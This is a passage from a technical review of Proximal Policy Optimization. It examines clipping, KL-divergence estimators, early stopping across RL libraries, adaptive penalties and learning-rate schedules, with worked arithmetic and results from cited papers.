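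These extremes are weak evidence of a large change in the policy, because each is the most extreme value in a large batch and a single unusual sample can produce it. Ant also has eight motors, and if the policy treats them independently, as most do, the ratio for an action is the product of eight separate ratios. Eight ratios of 1.2 multiply to 4.3, and eight of about 0.54 multiply to 0.007. The share of samples out of range better indicates how weakly clipping limits the change in the policy, and 30 percent is a large share.

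The average change in the policy can still be small. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO on Humanoid with well-tuned settings. PPO's largest ratios exceeded 1 + ε throughout training, but its average KL divergence stayed below 0.07, the limit they had set for TRPO. They also trained a version of PPO with the same clipped loss but without many smaller features of the usual implementation. Its KL divergence rose over the course of training, while the full version's peaked about halfway through and then fell. The clipped loss can't explain this difference, since both versions used it.

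### PPO without clipping

The smaller features come from OpenAI's own PPO program. Engstrom and colleagues list nine, none of them specific to PPO, and the 2017 paper barely mentions or leaves out most of them. They include scaling the rewards, normalizing the observations, choosing the initial weights in a particular way, lowering the learning rate during training, limiting the length of the gradient and clipping the critic's loss.

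Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Humanoid and Walker2d with every combination of four of these features, using five runs per combination and the best learning rate from a grid. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the initial weights each clearly affected the final reward.

They then compared PPO and TRPO, each with and without the features, and a version of PPO without clipping. Each average in the table comes from at least 80 trained agents.

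| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the features raised the average reward by as much as 557 on Walker2d, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 242. The features also had the larger effect on the other two tasks. On all three tasks, PPO with the features but no clipping earned more reward than PPO with clipping alone.

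Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping makes little difference once the features are in place. Their results support this on Hopper and Humanoid, where the 95 percent confidence intervals with and without clipping overlap. On Walker2d, however, PPO scored about 15 percent higher with clipping, and the intervals don't overlap. The comparison also favoured the unclipped version, because they searched for its best combination of features but used the usual combination for standard PPO. The Humanoid result is weaker evidence, because the reward was only about 800, whereas PPO averaged 6,621 there in Wang and colleagues' much longer runs.

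Wang and colleagues' agents, by contrast, failed on every task without clipping, probably because their learning rate was higher. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 on their simulated robots. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, the best unclipped settings had policy learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.0000725, 5 to 7.5 times lower than those of standard PPO on the same tasks. These much smaller steps seem to have restrained the policy in place of clipping.

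PPO's stability therefore seems to come from several restraints that can partly replace one another, including the learning rate, the number of gradient steps, the limit on gradient length and clipping. If so, the main benefit of clipping is that it allows a higher learning rate. Sun and colleagues showed that stopping an update early can also replace clipping.

Clipping still reduces the change in the policy, even though it doesn't bound it. When Wang and colleagues raised ε from 0.2 to 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences were much larger. At 0.6, the KL divergence in a single state could reach 40. This shows that clipping is indispensable at the learning rate they used, but they take it as evidence that clipping is indispensable in general.

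### What convergence proofs establish

Several groups have proved that versions of clipped PPO converge. These proofs give the method some theoretical basis, but each either changes the algorithm or assumes some of the control over policy changes that clipping fails to provide.

In *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, Huang and colleagues prove that a version of PPO reaches the best possible policy. Their simplest result is for a policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every state, and it assumes exact advantages and infinitely many visits to every state and action. For neural networks, they replace PPO's gradient steps with a two-stage update that first computes an improved policy directly and then trains the network to imitate it. The gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations, and the clip range affects only the constant factor. Separating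 the two stages makes the proof possible but also removes much of the interference between samples that pushes ratios out of range in ordinary PPO.

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, stay closer to the usual algorithm. They treat PPO as ordinary policy gradient ascent with extra steps that are slightly wrong. The first step on a batch follows the true gradient, apart from sampling error. For later steps, they prove that the error in the gradient is at most a constant R times the distance the parameters have moved since the batch was collected. If the learner could compute all these gradients exactly, then at some point during training the squared length of the true gradient would be at most

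2Δ/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

Here C is the number of batches, K is the number of steps per batch, η is the learning rate, Δ is the initial gap to the best achievable return, and G is a limit on the length of each step's gradient. More steps per batch shrink the first term and enlarge the second, so reusing data helps when the learning rate is small and hurts when it is large. With sampled data and minibatches, the bound also includes terms for sampling noise and critic error, which remain however long training lasts.

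Döring and colleagues call the constants in their bounds "huge" and offer the results as a guide to structure. Their version of clipping also omits the minimum, so it drops a sample's gradient whenever the ratio is out of range, even if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction. Clipping without the minimum failed on every task in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The most complete analysis so far is *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026). It covers PPO with its real clipping rule, many steps on each batch, and a critic that learns alongside the policy. This is difficult because errors in the critic and changes in the policy reinforce each other.

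Their main theorem bounds two averages over all of training: the squared length of the true gradient and the critic's squared error. It requires the policy's learning rate to be small enough relative to the critic's, because the feedback between policy and critic grows with the square of that ratio. If both learning rates and the KL divergence per update shrink on a set schedule, and batches grow, both averages fall at least as fast as T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates, so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many updates.

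The assumptions are strong:

- The average KL divergence from the old policy stays below a fixed budget after every gradient step.
- Every relevant action keeps at least some minimum probability.
- The critic can represent the true expected returns exactly, and its loss is well-behaved near the best solution.
- The learner does not normalize advantages, though many PPO programs do.
- The reward function stays the same throughout training.

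Su and colleagues assume the KL budget instead of deriving it from clipping. Their bound includes an error term from clipping that is proportional to the KL budget times (1 + 1/ε)². For a given budget, lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 makes this term about 3.4 times larger. A tighter clip range therefore weakens the guarantee, although Su and colleagues caution that the actual error need not follow the bound. They also say that their results don't cover unrestricted neural network PPO. Their experiments use tasks of two and eight steps to illustrate the mechanisms and don't test the predicted rate.

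A policy that has become nearly certain of a mediocre action usually has a gradient close to zero, so training can converge to a small gradient while performance is stuck on a plateau. These theorems also do not guarantee that performance never falls during training.

### Pulling the policy back

PPO's loss is flat beyond the clipping limit, so a sample that has passed its limit has no gradient to pull its ratio back. Wang and colleagues address this with a method called rollback, which makes the sample's objective fall beyond the limit at a rate of α times the size of the advantage. With an advantage of 1, ε at 0.2 and α at 0.3, the objective is 1.2 at the limit and 1.17 at a ratio of 1.3, so the gradient pulls the ratio back. As α grows without limit, the policy that maximizes the objective stays entirely within the clipping range. At the moderate values of α used in practice, the gradients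 from other samples can still outweigh this pull.

The variant that stops a sample's gradient at a KL threshold accounts for the other actions, but nothing moves the policy back once it has passed the threshold.

Truly PPO combines the two ideas. When the KL divergence in a sample's state is below the threshold, it uses the unclipped objective for that sample. Above the threshold, it also subtracts α times that KL divergence from the objective if the sample's ratio has moved in the direction its advantage favours, so the gradient can reduce the divergence directly. The table gives average rewards over the last 40 percent of training episodes, with ten runs per task.

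| Task | PPO | Rollback | KL threshold | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,511 | 6,857 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Swimmer | 100.1 | 116.1 | 98.6 | 94.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,047 | 5,159 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 2,963 | 3,264 |
| Walker2d | 3,276 | 3,850 | 3,635 | 4,085 |

Truly PPO did best on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, it reached a reward of 3,000 after about 244,000 steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO. Rollback alone did best on Humanoid and Swimmer, but it brought no clear gain on Atari games. All three variants changed the policy less than PPO did by the measure they were designed to control, either the ratio or the KL divergence. This supports the view that PPO performs worse because it limits policy changes too loosely, at least on some tasks. But part of the gain may come from tuning, because Wang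 and colleagues chose thresholds and penalties for their own variants and gave PPO the standard ε of 0.2.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a form of Truly PPO never makes the policy worse. The proof uses the largest KL divergence over all states and sets α to the coefficient from TRPO's theory, which is 39,600 times the largest advantage when γ is 0.99. In their robot experiments, they set α to 5. Like TRPO, the method in practice gives up its guarantee so that it can take usefully large steps.

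### Clip ranges that vary between samples

Other researchers keep the flat loss and change where it begins. They usually object that a fixed range hardly lets rare actions become more likely. *DCPO* (2025), a method for language models, makes the range depend on each token's old probability, so rare tokens have more room to change. *BandPO* (2026) derives the limits for each token from a trust region. It also addresses the opposite problem, that the upper limit has no effect on very common tokens.

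In *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO*, Mahmoud and Kaabouch (2026) widen the clip range when an action is already likely and its advantage is unusually large. *DCPO* treats action probability in the opposite way. Mahmoud and Kaabouch argue that such samples are more reliable evidence and can support a larger change. Their method scored 123 on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, compared with 20 for standard PPO. It scored 185 against PPO's 388 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and was slightly ahead on Acrobot, a swing-up task. But ε varied only between 0.195 and 0.205, and each method had three runs per task. Such a small change in the clip range is unlikely to explain such large differences in either direction, and chance is a more plausible explanation.

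## Tracking KL divergence and stopping an update early

Clipping acts on one sample at a time, and the clipped loss doesn't measure how far the policy as a whole has moved. Many PPO implementations therefore estimate the KL divergence between the old and new policies during an update, and stop the update early if the estimate gets too large. OpenAI's Spinning Up version of PPO includes this check. Other implementations use the estimate to set a penalty in the loss or to change the learning rate.

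### Estimating KL divergence from stored log-probabilities

An exact calculation needs the old policy's whole action distribution in every state. PPO stores only the log-probability of the action taken, and subtracting it from the new policy's log-probability gives log r, where r is the probability ratio. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways of turning this number into an estimate:

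- k1 = −log r
- k2 = (log r)² / 2
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The learner calculates one of these for each sample and takes the average.

The k1 estimator is log(π_old/π_new). Its average under the old policy is the KL divergence by definition, so it is unbiased. But it is negative for every action that has become more likely, so a small result depends on large positive and negative values cancelling. The k2 estimator is never negative, but it is biased. Its average is a slightly different measure of distance, which nearly matches the KL divergence when the two policies are close.

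The k3 estimator adds r − 1 to k1, which is −log r. Under the old policy, r averages to the sum of the new probabilities, which is 1, so the added term averages to zero and k3 stays unbiased. k3 is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1. The added term tends to be high when k1 is low, so adding it removes most of the noise.

In the earlier example, where a policy goes from an even split between two actions to a 60/40 split, the true KL divergence is 0.0204.

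| | Ratio | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action that became more likely | 1.2 | −0.182 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Action that became less likely | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Average | | 0.0204 | 0.0208 | 0.0204 |

With a minibatch of 64 such samples, the typical error of k1 is about 0.025, which is larger than the KL divergence it estimates. About one minibatch in five would give a negative estimate. The typical error of k3 is about 0.0003.

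Schulman ran a similar comparison with ten million samples from a normal distribution, shifting its mean first by 0.1 standard deviations and then by 1. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate, divided by the true KL divergence.

| True KL divergence | Bias of k2 | Spread of k1 | Spread of k2 | Spread of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.2% | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
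| 0.5 | 25% | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |

The disadvantage of k1 is greatest for small changes, which are what PPO has to measure. According to a copy of the request on Lightrun, a user of Stable-Baselines3, a popular reinforcement learning library, asked its developers in 2021 to replace k1 with a better estimator, partly because k1 can give negative values. The library now uses k3. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reports the same noise and negative estimates when researchers compare language models.

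According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only when the samples come from the distribution in the denominator of the ratio. If a learner reuses batches from older policies but compares the new policy with the most recent previous policy, k3 stays non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence between those two policies.

### Early stopping in three libraries

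Spinning Up, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL (a library that keeps each algorithm in a single file) all offer a target KL setting, but they use it differently.

| | Spinning Up | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | on, target 0.01 | off | off |
| Stops above | 1.5 × target | 1.5 × target | target |
| Estimator | k1 | k3 | k3 |
| Samples in the estimate | whole batch of 4,000 | one minibatch of 64 | last minibatch of 64 in the epoch |
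| Timing | before each gradient step | before each gradient step | after each epoch |
| Critic's training | continues | stops too | stops too |

By default, OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo* allows up to 80 policy steps per batch. Each step uses the whole batch, so noise in k1 matters less than it would with a minibatch. The critic trains separately and takes 80 steps even if the policy stops early.

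According to the comments in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the option exists because clipping is not enough to prevent large updates. For each minibatch, the program computes the loss and the k3 estimate. If the estimate is above 1.5 times the target, the program skips that gradient step and all remaining epochs. The policy and critic share one loss, so the critic also stops learning from the batch.

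CleanRL's *ppo_continuous_action.py* takes 32 gradient steps per epoch and compares the KL estimate with the target only at the end of each epoch. It computes the estimate just before the last step, so the comparison leaves out that step's effect. According to CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, the program records k1, k3 and the share of samples outside the clip range even when early stopping is off, so a user can still monitor the size of updates.

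The same KL target can have quite different effects in different libraries. With a target of 0.01, Stable-Baselines3 may stop after two or three gradient steps, while CleanRL always takes at least 32.

### Whether the KL limit or the clip range takes effect first

In the two-action example, the ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 are at the clipping limits for ε = 0.2, but the KL divergence of 0.0204 is already above the Spinning Up threshold of 0.015. If the policy changed this way in every state, the check would end the update at ratios of about 1.17 and 0.83, before any sample reached its clipping limit.

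The order reverses for rare actions, which reach the clipping limit while the KL divergence is still far below the threshold.

For continuous actions, suppose the policy is a normal distribution of fixed width and its mean shifts by the same number of standard deviations in every state. At a KL divergence of 0.015, about 24 percent of the ratios fall outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, however many joints the robot has. Wang and colleagues found more than 30 percent outside the range on three tasks when they used clipping alone. If the policy changed fairly evenly across states on those tasks, a KL limit of 0.015 would have ended many of the updates early.

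### The adaptive KL penalty

The 2017 PPO paper did not include early stopping. Its adaptive KL penalty instead adjusts β, the weight on the KL divergence, after each iteration. With d as the average KL divergence between the old and new policies after the update, the rule is:

- if d is above 1.5 times the target, double β;
- if d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β;
- otherwise, leave β unchanged.

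The new β applies to the next batch. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and reported that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them. The starting value of β also mattered little because the rule quickly corrected it. Updates only rarely ended far from the target KL divergence.

The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the old one as soon as it starts to move, whereas early stopping leaves the gradient unchanged until the update ends. But the rule for adjusting the penalty coefficient β can correct it only for the next batch, so an update that moves the policy too far is still applied.

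The doubling rule can also overshoot. For small policy changes, the surrogate rises in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence rises with the square of that size. If the optimizer fully maximizes the penalized objective, doubling β therefore halves the change and cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. Suppose the target is 0.01, so β stays the same when the KL divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. If an update has a KL divergence of 0.016, β doubles. The next update has a KL divergence of 0.004, so β halves, and the third update is back at 0.016. Real updates usually end before they reach the maximum, which reduces the overshoot.

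RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the distributed computing project Ray, combines the penalty with clipping by default. It starts β at 0.2, with a KL target of 0.01, a clip range of 0.3 and 30 epochs per batch. It multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL divergence is more than twice the target, and by 0.5 when it is less than half the target. In the Ray forum discussion *Diffrences between the PPO implementation and the origonal PPO paper*, a developer called the difference from the paper's rule marginal and preferred to keep RLlib's rule because changing it might upset users' tuned settings. By the same approximation as above, one change to β under RLlib's rule cannot move the KL divergence from one side of the accepted range to the other, so the rule avoids the alternation.

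Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample can reproduce the gradient of the clipped loss exactly. One can check this with the k3 estimator, whose gradient is (r − 1) times the gradient of the log-probability. The surrogate's gradient is r · A times the same quantity, so a coefficient of r · A/(r − 1) cancels it. With an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.3, the coefficient is about 4.3. Clipping is equivalent to keeping a sample's coefficient at zero until the sample reaches its clipping limit, then setting it to r · A/(r − 1), recalculated at every step. The adaptive penalty instead uses one coefficient for all samples throughout the update.

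### Early Stopping Policy Optimization

Sun and colleagues removed clipping altogether. Their method, Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), maximizes the plain surrogate objective and stops each update early to limit how far the policy moves. It tracks the average of |r − 1| over the samples, which they call the ratio deviation, rather than the KL divergence. On average, the ratio deviation is twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies in the states the old policy visited.

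They derive the method from a bound on the change in return:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · ( E[r · A] − C · E|r − 1| ), with C = γξ/(1−γ)

E is the average over the old policy's states and actions, and ξ is the largest absolute advantage, as in the TRPO bound. This version is more practical because a learner can estimate E|r − 1| from a batch, whereas TRPO's theorem requires the largest distance between the old and new policies in any state.

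However, the bound cannot guarantee an improvement at the usual discount factors. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so E[r · A] equals E[(r − 1) · A], which is at most ξ · E|r − 1|. At γ = 0.99, C is 99ξ, so the penalty is at least 99 times the largest possible gain. The right-hand side is therefore at most zero, which is its value when the policy doesn't change. It is also at most zero for any other γ of 0.5 or more.

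The bound becomes so loose at the step in the proof that multiplies a limit on how much the state distribution shifts by a limit on the new policy's average advantage in any state. That average is small when the two policies are close, so TRPO's penalty shrinks with the square of the policy change. Sun and colleagues replace the average with ξ, so their penalty shrinks only in proportion to the change. They acknowledge that using C directly would make the steps too small and set a fixed threshold instead, so the evidence for ESPO has to come from experiments.

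In each iteration, ESPO works as follows:

1. It collects a batch and estimates the advantages.
2. It trains on the batch for one epoch, using r · A without clipping.
3. It calculates the average of |r − 1|.
4. If the average is above 0.25, it ends the update. Otherwise it starts another epoch, up to a maximum of 20.

In the two-action example, the average of |r − 1| is 0.2, so ESPO would continue the update, while the default Spinning Up check would stop it. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by the same amount in every state, ESPO's threshold corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.05, more than three times the Spinning Up limit.

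Sun and colleagues compared ESPO with PPO and TRPO on simulated robots. They ran each method five times, with batches of 2,048 steps and a learning rate that fell from 0.0003 to zero, and tuned PPO's clip range. ESPO did much better than both on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d, where PPO levelled off after about a million steps while ESPO kept improving. ESPO also did best on three harder humanoid tasks (standing, walking and running), which TRPO failed to learn.

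More data reduced ESPO's advantage over PPO on Ant. With ten parallel workers, PPO beat single-worker ESPO on that task, though ESPO still did better on Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. When both methods used ten workers, they were about equal on Ant. Parallel ESPO stops an update only when the ratio deviation exceeds the threshold on every worker, because the more cautious rules that Sun and colleagues tried worked less well.

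### How much early stopping helps

The same experiments included ordinary clipped PPO with a KL limit of 0.01, which shows the effect of adding early stopping while keeping clipping. The KL limit substantially improved PPO on Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. This is better evidence for early stopping than ESPO's own results, because only one safeguard changed. However, the size of the benefit may depend on the number of epochs. The listed maximum for all the experiments was 20, twice the number in the 2017 robot experiments, and early stopping can prevent more excess updating when the maximum is high.

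In *An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Dossa, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that PPO's performance was sensitive to the number of update steps per batch, and that KL-based stopping reduced this sensitivity. They recommend early stopping as a convenient alternative to tuning that number.

Early stopping still requires tuning a KL threshold. *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* (2023), which trains one policy to control robots with different bodies, treats this threshold as a critical setting. Learning suffered with thresholds below the range it searched, which usually ended updates too soon, and with thresholds above that range, which let the policy change too much.

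It is less clear whether KL divergence or ratio deviation is the better measure for deciding when to stop. Sun and colleagues found that stopping at a ratio deviation of 0.25 worked better than stopping at a KL divergence of 0.05, their best KL threshold. These two limits are almost equivalent for an evenly shifted normal distribution, but in the experiments, policies with the KL limit ended their updates with a much smaller ratio deviation. Sun and colleagues suggest that using ratio deviation leads to more even changes across samples.

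Noise could also explain the difference. Their KL rule averages −log r (k1), and they list 32 samples per minibatch. If the check used only those 32 samples, the typical error in k1 near the threshold would be about 0.056, which is larger than the threshold itself, and many updates would stop too early by chance. The ratio deviation is far less noisy. A test with k3 would distinguish between the two explanations, but they did not run one.

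Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace PPO's instability to settings that are hard to tune one by one because they jointly determine the size of an update. They stop updates with a criterion that compares the trajectories of the old and new policies, and they found a scaling law that relates its single threshold to the number of trajectory batches. With this rule, PPO did better than earlier policy gradient methods on continuous-control tasks. They conclude that many improvements reported for other methods came from comparisons with poorly performing versions of PPO. Their result supports early stopping, but ESPO's large margins over clipped PPO may also be partly due to a weak baseline.

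### What a KL limit misses

Spinning Up, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL estimate the KL divergence only after changing the policy. If the estimate exceeds the limit, they stop the update but keep the policy that exceeded it, and use that policy to collect the next batch. TRPO instead tests each proposed step and shrinks it until the KL divergence is within the limit.

How far the KL divergence overshoots the limit depends on how many steps it takes to get there. If equal steps move the policy in the same direction, the KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the limit is 0.015. If the KL divergence is 0.014 after ten steps, the eleventh raises it to about 0.017. If it is 0.014 after one step, the second raises it to 0.056, nearly four times the limit. CleanRL's check after each epoch allows a similar overshoot. With a target of 0.01, a KL divergence of 0.009 after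 one epoch could reach 0.036 after two.

A program can save the parameters and restore them if the KL divergence exceeds the limit. Dossa and colleagues tested a version of this, called KLE-Rollback, and found that it also made PPO less sensitive to the number of update steps. The rollback in Truly PPO is a different method that changes the loss.

As in TRPO, the average can hide large changes in a few states. The earlier case, with a KL divergence of 1.0 in one percent of visited states and an average of 0.01, is within the Spinning Up limit. A KL divergence of 1.0 is a drastic change, like going from an even split between two actions to about 96.5 and 3.5 percent.

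The sample size affects whether a program detects such a change. The average over 4,000 samples usually stays close to 0.01, so Spinning Up would continue. In a minibatch of 64, a single sample of the action that has become unlikely adds about 0.027 to the k3 average, enough to exceed 0.015. About 27 percent of minibatches would contain such a sample, so Stable-Baselines3 would probably stop within a few steps. A little over half of its minibatches would contain none of the affected states and would show no change.

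The choice of estimator also matters. If an action becomes five times as likely, its k1 value is −1.6, which lowers the average and makes the change look smaller. Its k3 value is 2.4, which raises the average. Clipping doesn't stop the ratio from growing this much when the action's advantage is negative, so a second safeguard would be useful here, but one based on k1 can miss the change.

All three estimators use only the sampled action. In the earlier three-action example, the sampled action's ratio is 1, so k1, k2 and k3 are all zero, although the KL divergence in that state is 1.78. Over many visits to similar states, samples of the other actions would correct the estimate, but a rarely visited state may provide only one sample. A program can avoid this by storing the old policy's full distribution and calculating the KL divergence exactly, which is easy for normal distributions and small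 sets of actions.

Even an exact KL calculation covers only the states in the batch. A new policy may lead the agent to states the old one never reached, and the update may have greatly changed the agent's behaviour there because the policy uses the same parameters across states.

Despite these gaps, limiting the average change seems to restrain extreme changes in practice. Sun and colleagues found that both the KL limit and the ratio-deviation limit kept ratios well bounded on the four tasks where they examined this. One of these was Ant, where clipping alone had let ratios grow far beyond the clipping range. Large changes in a few samples apparently tend to come with a larger average change.

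Tracking KL divergence and stopping updates early don't limit the total change over many updates. For a normal distribution of fixed width, a KL divergence of 0.015 allows the mean to shift by about 0.17 standard deviations. After 100 such shifts in the same direction, the mean has moved by about 17 standard deviations, and the KL divergence between the first and last policies is about 150. Each update would still be within the limit, whether the policy was getting better or worse.

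### Unused data

Stopping early also reduces how much the policy and critic learn from each batch. If Stable-Baselines3 stops after two gradient steps, it has trained on only 128 of the 2,048 samples in a default batch, about 6 percent, and it discards the rest. The critic has also had only two steps to learn the new policy's returns. Spinning Up uses its whole batch in every step and trains the critic separately, so it loses less by stopping early.

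An occasional early stop may be worth the unused data, because it prevents further steps on an update that has already changed the policy a lot. If nearly every update stops after a few steps, the steps are probably too large. Raising the threshold would use more of the data but would also allow larger changes in the policy. A lower learning rate allows more steps within the same limit, and some programs use the KL estimate to adjust the learning rate automatically.

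## Adjusting the learning rate and the optimizer

Lowering the learning rate makes the policy change more slowly without discarding data. Robotics researchers often adjust the rate during training based on the measured KL divergence, while others lower it on a fixed schedule. In both cases, the optimizer, usually Adam, also affects the size of each step, and its steps can grow suddenly even when the learning rate stays the same.

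### A learning rate driven by KL divergence

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. By simulating 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics card, they finished training in under 20 minutes. Each iteration collected 98,304 samples and took 20 gradient steps, in five epochs of four minibatches. With a target KL of 0.01, their rule for the learning rate was:

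- if the KL divergence is above twice the target, divide the rate by 1.5, but never go below 0.00001;
- if it is below half the target, multiply the rate by 1.5, but never go above 0.01;
- otherwise, leave the rate unchanged.

Rudin and colleagues credit a similar rule to Heess and colleagues, who trained simulated walkers at DeepMind in 2017. The 2021 version spread through RSL-RL, the training library that grew out of the ANYmal work. Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) report in *RSL-RL* that the library now works out of the box with the robot simulators Isaac Lab, MuJoCo Playground and Genesis. RSL-RL's *Configuration* page lists the adaptive schedule as the default, with a starting learning rate of 0.001 and the same target and numbers of epochs and minibatches as in 2021.

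Zeeklog's Chinese-language tutorial *四足机器人强化学习* reproduces the code of an early version, which has the same constants. This code checks the KL divergence before every gradient step, so the learning rate can change 20 times per iteration. It also stores the mean and standard deviation of the old policy's action distribution in every state, so it can calculate the KL divergence exactly.

The learning rate can therefore change very quickly. Twelve reductions take it from 0.001 to the floor of 0.00001, and all twelve fit into one iteration. Such a run is quite possible because the code measures the KL divergence from the policy that collected the batch. A lower rate slows further movement but does not bring the policy back, so once the KL divergence is above 0.02, it tends to stay there until the next batch.

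The rule effectively stops an update gradually. After the first reading above the threshold, the learning rates are at most 2/3, 4/9, 8/27 and so on of the rate before that reading. The remaining steps therefore add up to at most two full steps, apart from the small contribution of the learning-rate floor. The KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the effect of these two steps depends on how large they are. If ten equal steps in the same direction bring the KL divergence to just over 0.02, two more would raise it to about 0.029. If a single step brings it to 0.02, two more would raise it to 0.18. The rule works well when the steps are already small, but it cannot undo a first step that was far too large.

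A quirk in the early code also raises the learning rate at the start of each iteration. Before the first gradient step, the old and new policies are identical, so the KL divergence should be zero, and the code leaves the rate unchanged when the value is exactly zero. But the code also adds 0.00001 inside a logarithm for each joint, which makes the computed divergence about 0.00012 for a robot with 12 joints. The code treats this as a very small policy change and raises the rate by half, unless it is already at its maximum.

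The learning rate stays level over many iterations only if reductions balance increases. The KL divergence must therefore exceed 0.02 in at least one of the 20 checks per iteration, on average. A target of 0.01 allows the policy to change more here than in Stable-Baselines3, where the same target stops an update at 0.015.

The rule tends to lower the learning rate as the policy becomes less random. If the policy is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, moving its mean by Δ gives a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). Halving σ quadruples the KL divergence for the same move, so the rate has to halve to keep the divergence the same. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), which trained a four-legged robot with a target KL divergence of 0.01, describes the intended result as wide exploration early in training and tighter updates later.

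One drawback is that the critic also learns more slowly. In the early RSL-RL code, a single Adam optimizer updates both the policy and the critic, so a large policy change also lowers the critic's learning rate. The critic may then need several iterations to learn the returns of a policy that has just changed a lot.

### Evidence for the adaptive rate

Many robotics projects still use the rule. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) calls it particularly important for two-legged robots with weak motors, which have to learn balance and walking at the same time. *P3* (2026), a method for training robots with learned state representations, reports that without the rule, some algorithms collapsed abruptly late in training.

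These reports are encouraging, but they don't show how much the adaptive rule helps. Rudin and colleagues varied the number of robots and the batch size, but not the learning rate rule. Few controlled studies compare the rule with a well-tuned fixed rate, which matters because any adaptive rule would look good next to a badly chosen one.

The rule can also fail. According to tedlin0913's *6 rl training*, the notes of a drone simulation project, the developers removed the adaptive rate because oscillations in the KL divergence drove the learning rate to zero within the first epoch. They switched to a fixed rate of 0.0003. This is one project's anecdote, but it fits the arithmetic above. Each reading above the threshold cuts the rate by a third, whether it comes from a brief spike or a lasting problem.

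Implementations differ in how easily the learning rate can fall to its floor. According to its *KL Adaptive* page, skrl, another robot learning library, uses the same factors of 2 and 1.5, with a default target of 0.008 and a floor of 0.000001. Its usage example adjusts the rate once per epoch, so a fall from 0.001 to the floor takes 18 epochs. In RSL-RL, where the floor is higher, the fall takes 12 gradient steps.

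A low fixed rate is the simplest alternative, but it makes training slow. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) cut a fixed rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 in an experiment with 8,192 parallel environments. This avoided an early plateau, but processing enough data took so long that the lower rate was impractical. Running more environments in parallel achieved the same result in much less time but required more hardware.

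### Linear annealing

Linear annealing lowers the rate in a straight line from its starting value η₀ to zero, or close to it:

η(t) = η₀ · (1 − t/T)

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is the planned length of the run. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) lists annealing among its PPO implementation details, and annealing was one of the features that clearly affected rewards in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

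Annealing helps at the end of a run because the gradient near a good policy is mostly sampling noise. With plain gradient steps at a constant rate η, a single parameter keeps moving around its best value with a variance of about ηs²/(2h), where h is the curvature of the loss and s² is the variance of the noise in each gradient. Halving the rate therefore halves the variance. A smaller final rate also makes the last few minibatches less likely to damage the policy. This risk is real, because returns varied widely when Jabs and colleagues updated the same trained policy with different minibatches.

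*Image-based wavefront correction using model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used PPO to correct distortions in an optical system and lowered the learning rate linearly from 0.001 to almost zero. Training became more stable and converged faster. Annealing can speed up learning because it allows a higher rate at the start than would be safe for the whole run.

Users have to know the length of the run in advance to set the schedule. Stable-Baselines3, for example, lets them set the learning rate as a function of the fraction of training remaining, which falls from 1 to 0. Someone who wants to continue a finished run has to choose a new schedule, because the old one has brought the rate to zero.

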